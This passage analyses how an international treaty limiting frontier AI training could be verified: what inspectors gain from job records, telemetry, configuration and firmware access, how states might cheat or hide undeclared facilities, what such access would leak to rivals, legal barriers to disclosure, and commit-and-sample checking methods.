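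Current firmware checks are therefore more useful for helping on-site inspectors than for replacing them. An inspectorate could start with fingerprints and attestation on the chips that already support them, and treat the results as one more thing a cheating operator would have to fake. Remote monitoring would probably have to wait for new hardware, and Baker and colleagues warn that states may need to replace insecure chips.

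## Whether wider access would catch a state that cheats

Job records, configuration settings and firmware reports share a weakness: they come from machines that the inspected party controls. An operator that has just finished a banned training run can also produce a log in which the run never took place. The main argument against wider access builds on this:

1. The operator writes the records that inspectors read.
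2. A state that has decided to cheat controls the operator.
3. False records cost very little compared with a secret training run.
4. Records therefore add nothing against a cheating state, which is the violator that matters most.

If this is right, states would expose their companies' secrets to a rival and in return catch only careless operators.

### Who writes the evidence

Operators write their own scheduler logs, just as states write the registers of chips that hardware-only inspection depends on. A register is useful because inspectors can check it against a count of the chips. Job records need a similar check against something the operator doesn't control.

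*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, describes a design in which inspectors attach simple devices to a data center's network cables. The devices record fingerprints of the traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic itself and a list of what each stretch of it contained. The design treats that list as a claim that inspectors can test by sampling. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) focuses on the cluster's link to the outside world. Both are early research, and neither is part of a working inspection system.

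It is sensible to design inspections on the assumption that the state controls the operator, and the *System overview* draft goes further by assuming that a government and all its domestic companies collude. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also considers violations by established companies that generally obey the law and by rogue academics. A company that broke the treaty without its government's knowledge would have to deceive that government as well as the inspectors. Records would help expose such a company, especially where a cloud provider and its customer keep separate logs.

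A state that controls a company also doesn't fully control everyone who works there. Baker and colleagues, a team led from the research organization RAND, counted the contributors that developers publicly listed for three leading models or model families: 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. They also listed people who would know about an undeclared run in a known facility: the researchers who did the work, the officials who ordered it, the engineers who defeated the monitoring, the staff who manage the cluster, and people whose legitimate projects were altered to provide cover.

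Falsifying records can increase the number of people who know about the cheating. If a log shows a team using 800 chips that it never used, the team's members could notice. Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees privately check their employer's declarations at an office that the inspectorate secures. Employees would visit regularly, so a visit would not mark anyone out as an informant.

A state could weaken this protection by restricting the work to a few loyal people and watching them closely. The smallest run that the MIRI draft bans would also need far fewer people than training a leading model, and AI systems are taking over more of the engineering.

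### What a false record has to match

A state can falsify one log entry with almost no effort, but a false account of a whole quarter is harder to produce because it has to agree with the other evidence, though some of that evidence is much harder to falsify than the rest.

Chip counters are a weak check on a state. Gargiulo and Kulp note that an operator can fake telemetry or replay old readings. According to Kimpson and colleagues, trustworthy counters would require tamper-resistant ways of reading the chips, which don't exist yet. Even if job records and telemetry agree, the operator's account could still be false.

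An electricity meter that inspectors control is better. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden computation could escape such a meter, as a share of what the chips could do at peak speed. With total energy as the only evidence and every unknown set in the cheater's favor, the upper limit was 116%, which is no limit in practice. (It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format.) A schedule designed to keep total energy looking normal hid at least 41%. When inspectors could rerun the declared work and the operator faced several other restrictions, the upper limit fell to 5.9%.

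These measurements come from Nvidia's A100 chip. If they carried over to the example facility, inspectors with only a meter could miss about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or thirty of the smallest banned training runs. With reruns and the other restrictions, they could miss at most about 4.5 × 10^24, or four such runs. The difference is probably the best available estimate of what records could add, because inspectors can only rerun declared work. The improvement is large, but it still wouldn't be enough to enforce the MIRI draft.

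The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place. A meter can help expose a banned run that an operator added to its honest work, but it can't show by itself that a banned run replaced that work. To detect a replacement, inspectors need to rerun samples of the declared work and check them against the recorded results. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to fabricate those results. Researchers have proposed defenses but have tested them only in limited experiments.

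Inspectors could also compare an operator's claims with its network traffic. If the operator says it served millions of users for a month, the users' questions and answers must have crossed the link to the outside world. A training run inside the building needs much less outside traffic. The operator could invent users, but it would have to produce answers that matched a later rerun.

Records are easy to falsify if nobody checks them, but nobody has established how hard it would be for a state to falsify a quarter's records well enough to pass all these checks together. If a treaty gave inspectors job logs but no independent meters, no reruns and no private contact with staff, the argument against wider access would be largely correct.

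### Five ways to break the treaty

Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to detect, so averages are a poor guide to how well an inspection system works. The table therefore compares five violations separately. Hardware-only inspection here includes power meters, and each later column shows what one further kind of access would add to it. Cells marked "Evidence" rest on an experiment or a calculation from known quantities, while those marked "Judgment" rest on untested reasoning.

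| Violation | Hardware only | Job records and telemetry | Configurations | Firmware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large run in a declared facility | Fair: power use distinguished training from inference on single chips and in a simulated facility (evidence) | Large gain if inspectors can rerun samples, which leaves much less room for hidden work (evidence) | Some gain: slow links limit which racks could have trained together (evidence) | Small gain: shows which firmware produced the readings (judgment) |
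| A run divided into many jobs | Fair: a meter can detect short bursts of training but can't tell which model they served (evidence) | Large gain if the records include checkpoint histories, otherwise small (judgment) | Small gain: no help if the jobs use the same racks in turn (judgment) | Small gain now, larger if future chips sign logs of the model files they use (judgment) |
| Large-scale post-training presented as service to users | Poor: writing attempts probably looks like ordinary inference (judgment) | Some gain: telemetry exposed most training mixed with inference, but nobody tested ordinary reinforcement learning (evidence) | Small gain: a single rack can exceed the limit within a week (evidence) | Small gain: approved firmware supports both uses (judgment) |
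| Prohibited research done by running existing models | None: the chips do the same work as in permitted inference (judgment) | Small gain: shows who ran a model and for how long, but not why (judgment) | Almost none: this research needs few chips (judgment) | Small gain: future chips might confirm which model ran (judgment) |
| Training in an undeclared facility | Poor: can reveal only that chips are missing from declared sites (judgment) | Small gain: researchers may disappear from the records (judgment) | Almost none (judgment) | Small gain: missing chips may fail a location check (judgment) |

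Even the cells marked as evidence rest on small experiments. Kimpson detected training bursts of five seconds to four minutes on a single chip, and *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* tested telemetry on at most eight chips.

Job records are most clearly unsuited to catching prohibited research. The MIRI draft restricts research that would make AI more capable, as well as large training runs. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so much of this research could take place outside declared facilities.

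Researchers inside a data center could have an existing model propose ideas, write the code and interpret the results, while the job record would show an ordinary inference service. To find the research, inspectors would need to know the content of the model's inputs and outputs. Scher suggests that classifiers could examine all prompts, tool use and outputs. AI companies already screen for other kinds of misuse, so adding AI research to the list would be fairly easy. It would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covered everything, and users could disguise their requests.

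A milder option is for high-risk organizations to keep meeting notes, code changes and records of their computing, and to give inspectors selected documents on request. Inspectors could compare these with the products the organization releases. Scher expects states to accept this more readily than permanent auditors in the building, but considers it weaker evidence. States that agree to a treaty restricting research therefore need either to allow a kind of access not compared in the table or to accept violations that inspectors can't detect.

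### Facilities that nobody declared

Records from declared sites reveal little about undeclared ones. They can help indirectly if chips go missing from a declared site or if researchers stop appearing in its records without explanation. Inspectors would have neither clue if the state never declared the chips and staffed the undeclared site with people who had never worked at a declared one.

The main ways to find such sites are satellite imagery, intelligence work, informants and chip tracking. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Those chips would amount to about as many H100-equivalents as Abilene has, or more, because many recent chips count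 as more than one. Nothing suggests that they are all in one place.

Satellite images help find large data centers, which have distinctive cooling equipment. In one open-source test, a classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents) and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could find most unconcealed sites down to about this size but could not rule out deliberately hidden ones of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They acknowledge that the 10,000 figure rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

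A state could break the MIRI draft's limits on training at a site too small for satellites to find reliably. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the size satellites can reliably find, could complete the smallest banned training run in 12 to 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that if inspectors can't find hidden sites, they will monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show".

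Wider access to declared sites could help even if a state can cheat elsewhere, because a secret site is expensive. The state would have to obtain chips without leaving a gap in the register, build and staff the site, and accept a much smaller one than it could use openly. If inspectors see only hardware, the state can avoid most of this by cheating in the data centers it has already declared. Wider access would remove the easiest option, but its value would depend on how hard it would be for the state to hide a second site.

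Access to declared sites could also limit what a secret project achieves. Scher points out that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, so a secret project would benefit from testing its ideas on a large cluster. Most large clusters would be under inspection. If inspectors could review the code of permitted training runs, perhaps with automated tools, they might notice unpublished methods. This would deny the project the largest computers, though the state could still use the methods at its secret site.

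### Deterring a state that must stay hidden

An inspectorate doesn't have to catch every violation to discourage them. The *System overview* draft borrows a model from cryptography of a "covert adversary", which cheats only if it expects to remain undetected. Such a state should decide against cheating when:

chance of exposure × cost of exposure > expected gain

If a state would lose five times as much from exposure as it hoped to gain by cheating, any chance of exposure above 20% should deter it. Several weak checks can together make exposure likely. If a violation had to get past five independent checks, each with a 20% chance of catching it, the chance of exposure would be about 67%.

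Records might be worth having even if a state could falsify them. Under hardware-only inspection, an operator with something to hide can say nothing. If it has to submit records, it must make specific false statements, which can be exposed long after a three-day training run has ended. A former employee might reveal the lie, or a later audit might find the same chips credited to two jobs. A proven lie is also harder to excuse as an accident than an unexplained rise in power use.

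The calculation holds only if the checks are independent. If job records, telemetry and network settings all reach inspectors through the same compromised firmware, five checks may be no more likely to catch cheating than one. The *System overview* draft also notes that a state could build a copy of the inspection equipment, practice against it in secret, and cheat only when it expected to succeed.

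The greatest uncertainty is how much a government thinks it would gain by cheating, and inspectors can do little to change that belief. A government that thought superintelligence would give it a decisive advantage might not fear sanctions, because it would expect to be too powerful for anyone to punish. A government that shared the treaty's premise would see a secret superintelligence as a danger to itself and might not want to build one.

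They can still make a useful violation harder. The smallest banned run would use less computation than training DeepSeek-V3 did, so one such run would bring a state little closer to superintelligence. A serious attempt would need much larger runs or a long series of small ones. If each of ten runs had an independent 10% chance of being exposed, the chance of exposing at least one would be about 65%. Inspectors might therefore deter a sustained program even if they would probably miss any single small run. This reasoning applies less to a violation that succeeds all at once, since exposure afterward doesn't remove a finished model.

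### False alarms

Checks sensitive enough to deter a state will also cast suspicion on innocent operators. Kimpson and colleagues chose a 1% false-alarm rate for their simulated facility meter. At that rate, a real meter testing each five-minute period would produce about three false alarms per day at every site.

Compute accounting can also raise false alarms. Inspectors have to assume that an operator ran its declared work efficiently, since a generous allowance for waste would leave room for a hidden run. But Baker and colleagues note that utilization can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the work and the equipment. An honest operator with badly written software would appear to have chip-hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help such operators become more efficient, possibly with compensation.

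When violations are rare, even a good test can flag more honest sites than cheaters. If one of 100 declared facilities is cheating, a test that catches 90% of cheaters and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites would flag about five honest ones, and a flagged site would have only about a 15% chance of being the cheater. A site that also failed a second, independent test of the same accuracy would have about a 77% chance of being the cheater.

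Wider access also benefits honest states. If a power meter shows a night of unexplained heavy use, job records and a rerun of a sample of the work may show that a customer was simulating the weather. But records can be lost too, sometimes for the same reason as other evidence. A power cut might erase a night's logs and interrupt the meters, leaving the inspectorate with suspicious gaps in both that share an innocent cause.

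According to the *System overview* draft, the agreement will soon collapse if inspectors treat every fault as a deliberate violation, but a cheating state can pass off its violations as malfunctions if they accept every fault as an accident. The draft cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning about acting on ambiguous technical evidence. It recommends testing the system in advance to learn which faults are common, and agreeing on a procedure for deciding whether a fault is due to error or malice.

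Baker and colleagues outline how such a procedure might escalate. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, and could then investigate the suspicious facility or team more closely. If doubts remained, they might demand more intrusive access than the treaty normally allowed, or a temporary shutdown of some chips. Other states could also impose partial penalties, so that nobody could build up a large violation from many ambiguous ones. A hardware-only treaty leaves out most of the steps between asking questions and demanding a shutdown.

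Inspectors also have to work out whether a customer, the cloud company or the government was responsible for a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations that they could reasonably be expected to notice first. Inspectors would then suspect the party named in a prompt report or, if no report came, the party that had a duty to make one. This inference depends on detailed records, because a cloud company that doesn't keep them can plausibly say that it noticed nothing.

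### How three reports rate these methods

Three long reports from 2024 and 2025 assessed how well states could verify rules on AI. In one, Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the long term, concluding that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, network taps, external sensors, whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence. But they expect that cheaters could probably defeat the technical layers until research makes substantial progress.

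*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, rated agreements instead of individual methods. It judged that states could not verify rules on data center computing adopted today, but could after five years of serious effort. One workable scheme would need special-purpose verification hardware in data centers, plus a separate data center that both sides had checked and trusted with private information. The report found that satellites and spying are of limited use for learning what another state's computers are doing, so the inspected state would have to cooperate.

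MIRI's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* is more cautious about the problem most like the one the treaty poses. It says it "appears difficult" to verify that known chips are not carrying out a large training run.

| Method | Baker and colleagues | *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning declared work | Plausible, but needs trusted clusters and better defenses against fabricated results | Needs computers that both sides trust, which is "a tall order" |
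| Recognizing training from power use | A supplement, too coarse to be sufficient alone | Likely difficult, but easier with temporary access to code |
| Monitoring or limiting networks | The strongest network taps need redesigned hardware | Bandwidth limits look especially promising |
| Security features in chips | Could reveal the most, but have severe unsolved security problems | Existing chips may not withstand a well-resourced state |
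| Whistleblowers and interviews | Nearly ready to use, with unclear effectiveness | Likely to be effective |

The three reports are not fully independent. Miles Brundage is an author of the RAND-led and Oxford reports, and Aaron Scher is an author of the Oxford and MIRI reports. All three appeared before the 2026 experiments on power use and telemetry, which make recognizing training look more feasible, at least on a few chips. The Oxford scheme and much of the RAND-led one also depend on trusted computers for reruns, a problem the experiments did not solve.

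The ratings also depend on the size of the violation. Baker and colleagues had much larger violations in mind than the smallest runs that the MIRI draft bans, so their optimism doesn't fully extend to those runs. Harack and colleagues assumed that developers could spread training across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which would make cheating harder to catch.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that greater access, such as physical inspections, can often make up for technology that isn't ready. A state that wanted an agreement soon might therefore have to let more inspectors into its data centers at first, and could admit fewer once the inspectors had instruments they trusted.

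## What the wider access would reveal to a rival

An international inspectorate would probably employ people from rival states, and whatever they learned could reach those states' companies and intelligence agencies. Honest operators would face this risk too. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without enough restraint could compromise sensitive information and hinder innovation. They worry most about models, data and code, which basic job records, network settings and firmware reports mostly leave out. But these records would still show how a developer works, and some users would want to hide even the fact that they use AI chips.

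### Job records and the people behind them

Three months of job records would show a rival how many large training runs a developer started, when, on how many chips, and which ones ended early. The rival could find the developer's main projects by sorting the records by chip time, since large training runs use far more of it than other jobs. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) analyzes six months of logs from two clusters at Shanghai AI Laboratory. In the newer cluster, main training runs accounted for 3.2% of jobs but 94% of chip time. Evaluations, which test how well a model performs, accounted for 92.9% of jobs but only 0.8% of chip time.

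The developer bears most of this loss. A competitor that saw the developer begin a run three times larger than any before could guess roughly when the next model would appear. It might also avoid an approach that the developer had abandoned after two expensive weeks. But the log wouldn't reliably explain the failure. About 40% of jobs in the Shanghai clusters failed, some because of hardware faults. Such secrets also lose value fairly quickly. The Shanghai researchers published their own logs about seven months after the last entry.

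The wider access would also expose cloud customers' business plans. If a drug company's account grew from ten chips to a thousand, its competitors would learn that it had started a large project. The access would also reveal the cloud provider's biggest customers and how much of its capacity was idle, which would help anyone negotiating a price with the provider.

Even a simple log of names and times would harm military and intelligence agencies most. Harack and colleagues assume that these agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty might have to cover that work. Removing an agency's name from the log would not fully protect the agency, because a rival might still infer a coming operation from a sudden rise in computing at one site.

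Telemetry adds to these losses because the measurements that help an inspector recognize training can also help a rival identify a model. The dataset behind *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) pairs scheduler logs and chip measurements with labels for ten common neural networks, so that researchers could try to tell the networks apart. A developer's unpublished design would be harder to identify because a rival would have no labeled examples of it.

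### What a rival could infer from one job

The invented job record from the example facility shows 1,000 chips running for 96 hours. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so the job used about 240,000 H100-hours. Suppose telemetry shows 40% utilization and the rival correctly guesses that the program used 16-bit arithmetic.

| What the rival wants to know | What the job supports |
|---|---|
| Computation used | About 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP |
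| Cost of the chip time | $480,000 to $960,000, at an assumed $2 to $4 per H100-hour |
| Size of the model | Unclear: 8 billion parameters trained on 7.1 trillion tokens would fit, and so would 53 billion on 1.1 trillion |
| Full cost of developing the model | At least the cost of this job, if the job contributed to the model |
| Training data, methods and quality of the result | Almost nothing |

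A rival could estimate the computation much more accurately than outsiders usually can. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels its estimates for published models as accurate within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on the evidence. A rival that had the chips and hours from a job record, and knew the number format but not the utilization, could assume Epoch AI's typical range of 30–50% for large training runs. That would put the total between 2.6 × 10^23 and 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, a range of less than a factor of two.

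Measured utilization alone would show a rival how well a developer's engineers keep their chips busy. Epoch AI had utilization estimates for only 22 models in one analysis of training trends.

The model's size stays uncertain because the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives only the product of parameters and tokens. A developer could reach the same product by training a small model on a lot of text, to make it cheap to run, or a larger model on less. A rival could narrow the possibilities by combining the record with other clues, such as the memory the job used or the size of its checkpoints.

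A rival could learn even less about the total budget from a single job, because developers also pay for staff, data and unsuccessful attempts. A researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies as "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find good training methods. The sample job might be one of those experiments. A full quarter of records would expose far more about a developer's spending than any one entry, because a rival could add up the experiments as well.

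The same calculation gives a roughly correct result for a leading model. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) states that Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s for 54 days. That is about 21 million H100-hours, which would cost $42 million to $85 million at the assumed prices and yield about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization. Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25. Meta's paper describes the 54 days as one part of the training run, which probably explains much of the gap. A rival with records for only part of a run would similarly underestimate its total compute.

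### Configurations and network records

To train a model on thousands of chips, a developer has to decide which chips hold which layers, how many copies of the model to train at once, and when the copies exchange results. A poor arrangement leaves expensive chips waiting for data, so developers put a lot of engineering work into finding a good one.

Jiang and colleagues, from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Huawei Cloud, show how much of this arrangement is visible from outside the job. Customers of the Huawei platform they studied kept their settings private, which made it hard for the provider to find out why training had slowed down. The researchers therefore built LLMPrism, a system that uses only the switches' records of which machines exchanged data, when and how much. It works in three steps:

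1. It groups chips that communicate with each other, since chips working on different jobs have no reason to.
2. It separates two kinds of traffic. Chips that hold successive layers of a model send each other messages of a consistent size, while chips that hold copies of the same layers exchange larger amounts in pieces of varying size.
3. It marks the end of each training step by finding the burst in which the copies combine their updates.

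In tests on real jobs, LLMPrism identified every training job and its arrangement from one minute of switch records. It reconstructed the timing of the work to within 0.3%. The records don't show how work is arranged inside a single machine, because communication there doesn't cross the switches.

Network records detailed enough to enforce a bandwidth limit could reveal engineering details that the developer never declared. A total of the bytes crossing each link would reveal less. Such a disclosure would harm the company that designed the training run, which is often the data center operator's customer.

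Disclosing configurations would also create a security risk for everyone at the site. A list of network devices, management controllers and administrator accounts would save an attacker weeks of exploration. The operator could change passwords after an inspection but could not easily rearrange the network.

### Firmware, code and data

Access to firmware would harm the chip maker first, because its source code is a trade secret and reviewers may find flaws in it. Even from a list of version numbers, an inspector could tell which machines still run a release with a known weakness. The British evaluators who found flaws in Huawei's products had every reason to tell the company, but an inspector working for a rival intelligence agency might keep quiet about a serious flaw and pass it on to the agency.

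Revealing a chip's firmware would create risks well beyond the inspected facility, because every chip of that model runs the same firmware. If Chinese inspectors found a flaw in Nvidia's code at an American data center, China might be able to exploit it against Nvidia's customers in Europe or against an American military system. Sharing fingerprints of approved firmware carries much less risk, since nobody can reconstruct a program from its fingerprint.

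Training code and data expose a developer's methods directly. A rival could learn from the code how the developer chose its text, scored its model's attempts and kept the training stable. The data might also contain private material from customers or text licensed under strict terms. A copy of the finished model's parameters would be worse still, because the rival could run the model without paying to develop it.

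Job logs can expose some code by accident, since an operator's scheduler may store the scripts that start each job. Rerunning a sample of the declared work is a larger problem because it requires the code, the data and a saved copy of the model. Unless the inspectorate can rerun the work without seeing any of these, the most effective check for a false record also reveals the most valuable secrets.

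### What developers withhold and what one engineer took

Developers' public reports give some idea of what they consider sensitive. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers changed the questions and added companies. Training data and training compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it used 6 × 10^23 FLOP for its main model, but gave no figure in 2025. Stanford HAI, which publicized the results, noted that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4.

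Companies may withhold such figures to avoid criticism or lawsuits as well as to protect an advantage. IBM scored 95, so at least some businesses can disclose extensively. But the MIRI draft limits the computation used in a training run, and inspectors would be asking companies for a figure they have become less willing to publish.

A court case gives more direct evidence that the technical details are worth stealing. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that Linwei Ding copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents from Google's network between about May 2022 and April 2023. The documents described Google's AI chips, a custom network card, and the software that coordinates thousands of chips as one supercomputer. Tom's Hardware adds that they also covered the software for scheduling work across clusters. Ding told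 potential investors in China that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

Much of this material concerns the layers of a data center that a broader inspection would cover, though Ding took design documents, not logs of past jobs. Google's domestic competitors would have wanted it too. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that Google meant some of the chip designs to give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft. A state's own companies may therefore be reluctant to cooperate with inspectors even if the state doesn't much fear its rival.

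### Legal barriers to disclosure

A government that signed a treaty would also have to make it legal for companies to comply. In the United States, theft of a trade secret carries up to 10 years in prison for each count, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. These laws would not normally apply to inspectors who stayed within the access authorized by the treaty and its implementing law. A dispute over compensation is more likely. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so a developer might demand payment if the government required it to reveal them.

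Export controls are a more immediate obstacle. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national as an export to that person's country, even inside the United States. Letting someone examine equipment can count as a release, so a Chinese inspector who studied the inside of an advanced server might need a license, whether or not the inspection included software. In China, the Data Security Law requires official approval before a company gives data stored there to a foreign court or law enforcement agency.

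Contracts between cloud providers and their customers usually promise confidentiality, except where the law requires disclosure. A national law could use that exception to open job records to inspectors. Foreign customers are harder to deal with. A European company might object that the user names in a log are personal data under European privacy law, and a foreign government that rented chips might refuse outright.

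The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada bars each government from requiring access to source code as a condition of selling or using software, but lets regulators demand it for a specific investigation or inspection. The CPTPP, a trade agreement among mostly Pacific countries, has a similar ban for mass-market software. Neither agreement binds the United States and China to each other. These clauses matter most for a review of firmware source code, because job records and network settings are not source code.

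A government that wanted the treaty could overcome these barriers by passing a law, issuing licenses and agreeing on exceptions with its trading partners. But the barriers could delay inspections by years, and they would give a reluctant government respectable reasons to refuse.

### The argument that the secrets leak anyway

The AI Frontiers commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that states should accept these losses. It proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside the other country's AI companies, with access to internal logs, code and messages. It says this would change little because states can already steal most of what the inspectors would see.

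Its reasoning is that companies hold their secrets loosely. Employees move between competitors, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on company-wide chat. Even if companies stopped this, a foreign government could bribe or threaten employees, break into networks, or hide spyware in equipment before delivery. If a country tried to race ahead, its methods would therefore leak and its rival would catch up anyway.

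The Ding case supports part of this argument. One engineer copied documents for about 11 months, uploading them to an ordinary personal account, and kept his job for roughly eight more months before he resigned. A capable intelligence service could presumably use more advanced methods.

But the case also shows that a theft can reveal much less than treaty access would. Ding took what one employee could reach, and the collection ended in 2023. According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". A buyer of such documents can't easily tell whether they are complete or whether the company has since abandoned the design. An inspector with lawful access could read the latest version and ask an engineer to explain it.

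Theft also carries a risk of penalties that treaty access would not, though a state can often deny involvement. A jury convicted Ding of trade secret theft and economic espionage in January 2026. In August the judge upheld the theft counts but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit. Hess (2026), in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*, reported in October that the United States had imposed sanctions on entities tied to Ding. Ding is appealing the conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

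One clumsy theft is weak evidence about what states can do, because the public mostly hears about thieves who get caught. If Chinese or American intelligence already has a leading developer's code, outsiders probably wouldn't know. The AI Frontiers argument is probably strongest for a few valuable items, such as a model's parameters or an important new training method, because spies would look for those first. It is weaker for the routine operational details in a complete set of job records. Spies wouldn't risk much to get records of three years of failed experiments, but a competitor given those records could learn a good deal.

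A rival can copy a method from one useful stolen document, but inspectors need a nearly complete account of a facility's work to show that no banned training took place. States would hardly need inspectors if espionage already gave them such an account. Access complete enough to verify the treaty must therefore reveal more than theft usually does, unless the inspectorate can check records without reading them.

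Mutual access would help, as AI Frontiers could reply, because each state would learn about the other and neither would suffer a one-sided loss. But the exchange would rarely be equal, since the state with the better methods would reveal more than it learned. Its companies would bear that loss, while the whole country would benefit from the treaty.

A halt also leaves methods for training very large models with little commercial use, because nobody may train such models. But if the treaty collapsed, both states would resume the race knowing each other's methods, and the weaker one would start from a better position. Methods that save computation are more dangerous to share, because they would help a cheating state train a more capable model at a small hidden site. Leaking these methods through inspections could therefore make the treaty harder to enforce.

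### What hardware-only inspection gives away

Hardware-only inspection also carries risks. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns in *Verification of Frontier AI* that basic facts such as location and computing capacity could reveal other strategically sensitive information. For large commercial developers, much of this basic information is already public or easy to estimate. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI together held about 20–30% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. An exact count would be more precise, but it would not greatly change a rival's understanding.

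For a military or intelligence data center, the same count could reveal the scale of a secret program. Inspectors who traced the power feeds and cooling pipes would also learn which equipment an attacker would have to disable to shut the site down. Job records would not contain that information.

Chip makers and developers that build their own equipment could also lose secrets. Google's network card was among the secrets in the Ding case, and an inspector who opened a machine to look for undeclared devices could photograph such a card. The cabling would show how the designer had connected the racks, but not how a particular job used them. Fast power measurements, if the treaty allowed them, would reveal more.

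Serial numbers could be the most embarrassing evidence for some states. If a Chinese facility held restricted Nvidia chips, the United States could use the serial numbers to trace them to the company that first bought them, exposing a smuggling route. An operator with such chips might prefer to share its job records rather than its serial numbers.

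## Ways to check records without handing them over

Inspectors can learn what they need from an operator's records without taking a copy away. The simplest method is supervised reading, in which inspectors read the records on one of the operator's computers at the data center while the operator's staff watch. Inspectors leave phones and cameras outside, and the staff check the inspectors' notes before they leave. The inspectorate then gets only a conclusion, such as whether the listed jobs account for the quarter's chip-hours.

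This needs no new technology, and it suits long lists of routine jobs, which nobody could memorize. But the facts a rival would most want are often short enough for an inspector to remember, such as that one team held most of the chips for a month. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that software has an advantage over a human inspector here, because both sides can examine every byte of a program and confirm that it doesn't keep or send anything extra.

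Supervised reading also leaves the operator in control of what appears on the screen. A log that someone rewrote the night before a visit looks the same as one that has been there for months. A commitment lets inspectors detect such changes with little effort. Each night, the operator computes a fingerprint of that day's log and sends only the fingerprint to the inspectorate. At the next visit, inspectors compute the fingerprint of the log they are shown and compare it with the one they received. If anyone has changed even one entry since, the fingerprints won't match. The operator could still write a false log on the day itself, but it would have to do so before it knew what inspectors would ask.

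Short records need protection against guessing. A rival that knows the format of a job record could compute fingerprints for every plausible user, chip count and start time until one matched. The usual remedy is to add a long random number to each record before fingerprinting it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* addresses the same problem for text that a model sends to users. A single token can be recovered from its fingerprint immediately, because a typical model has only about 200,000 possible tokens. A specialized chip searching for a month could recover sensible phrases of up to about seven tokens, so the paper recommends sending at least ten tokens at a time.

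### Commit, sample and check

A commitment shows that a record hasn't changed, but not that it was true to begin with. Testing that means rerunning some of the recorded work without showing inspectors the developer's secrets. Researchers have therefore proposed a procedure in which computers do the reading:

1. As a job runs, the operator saves a record of each interval of work, perhaps ten minutes long. It contains the code, the data, and the model's parameters at the start and end. The operator keeps the record and sends the inspectorate a commitment to it.
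2. Weeks later, the inspectorate picks some of the intervals at random.
3. The operator loads those records into a sealed environment, a small group of computers with no uncontrolled connection to the outside.
4. The computers confirm that the records match the commitments, rerun the work, and compare the result with the recorded one. They can also check whether the work was legal.
5. Only an answer in an agreed format leaves, such as "all passed" or the fingerprints of the intervals that failed.

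Most of these methods go back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). In that design, each chip's firmware would save a copy of the parameters in its memory at random moments and log a fingerprint of them. The developer would have to produce a training history that explained every logged fingerprint. Rerunning the whole history would take as much computation as the original training, so inspectors would rerun only short stretches between neighboring checkpoints, on an isolated cluster that both sides trusted.

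Shavit took the idea of rerunning short stretches of training from earlier research on proving who had trained a model. Other researchers had already found ways to fool that method with invented training histories. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed stronger tests in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. One requires the developer to commit in advance to the random seed used in training. Another uses a model's tendency to temporarily overfit to data it has just seen, which helps show whether particular data was part of the training. In experiments, the tests caught every attack known from the earlier research, but they may not catch attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

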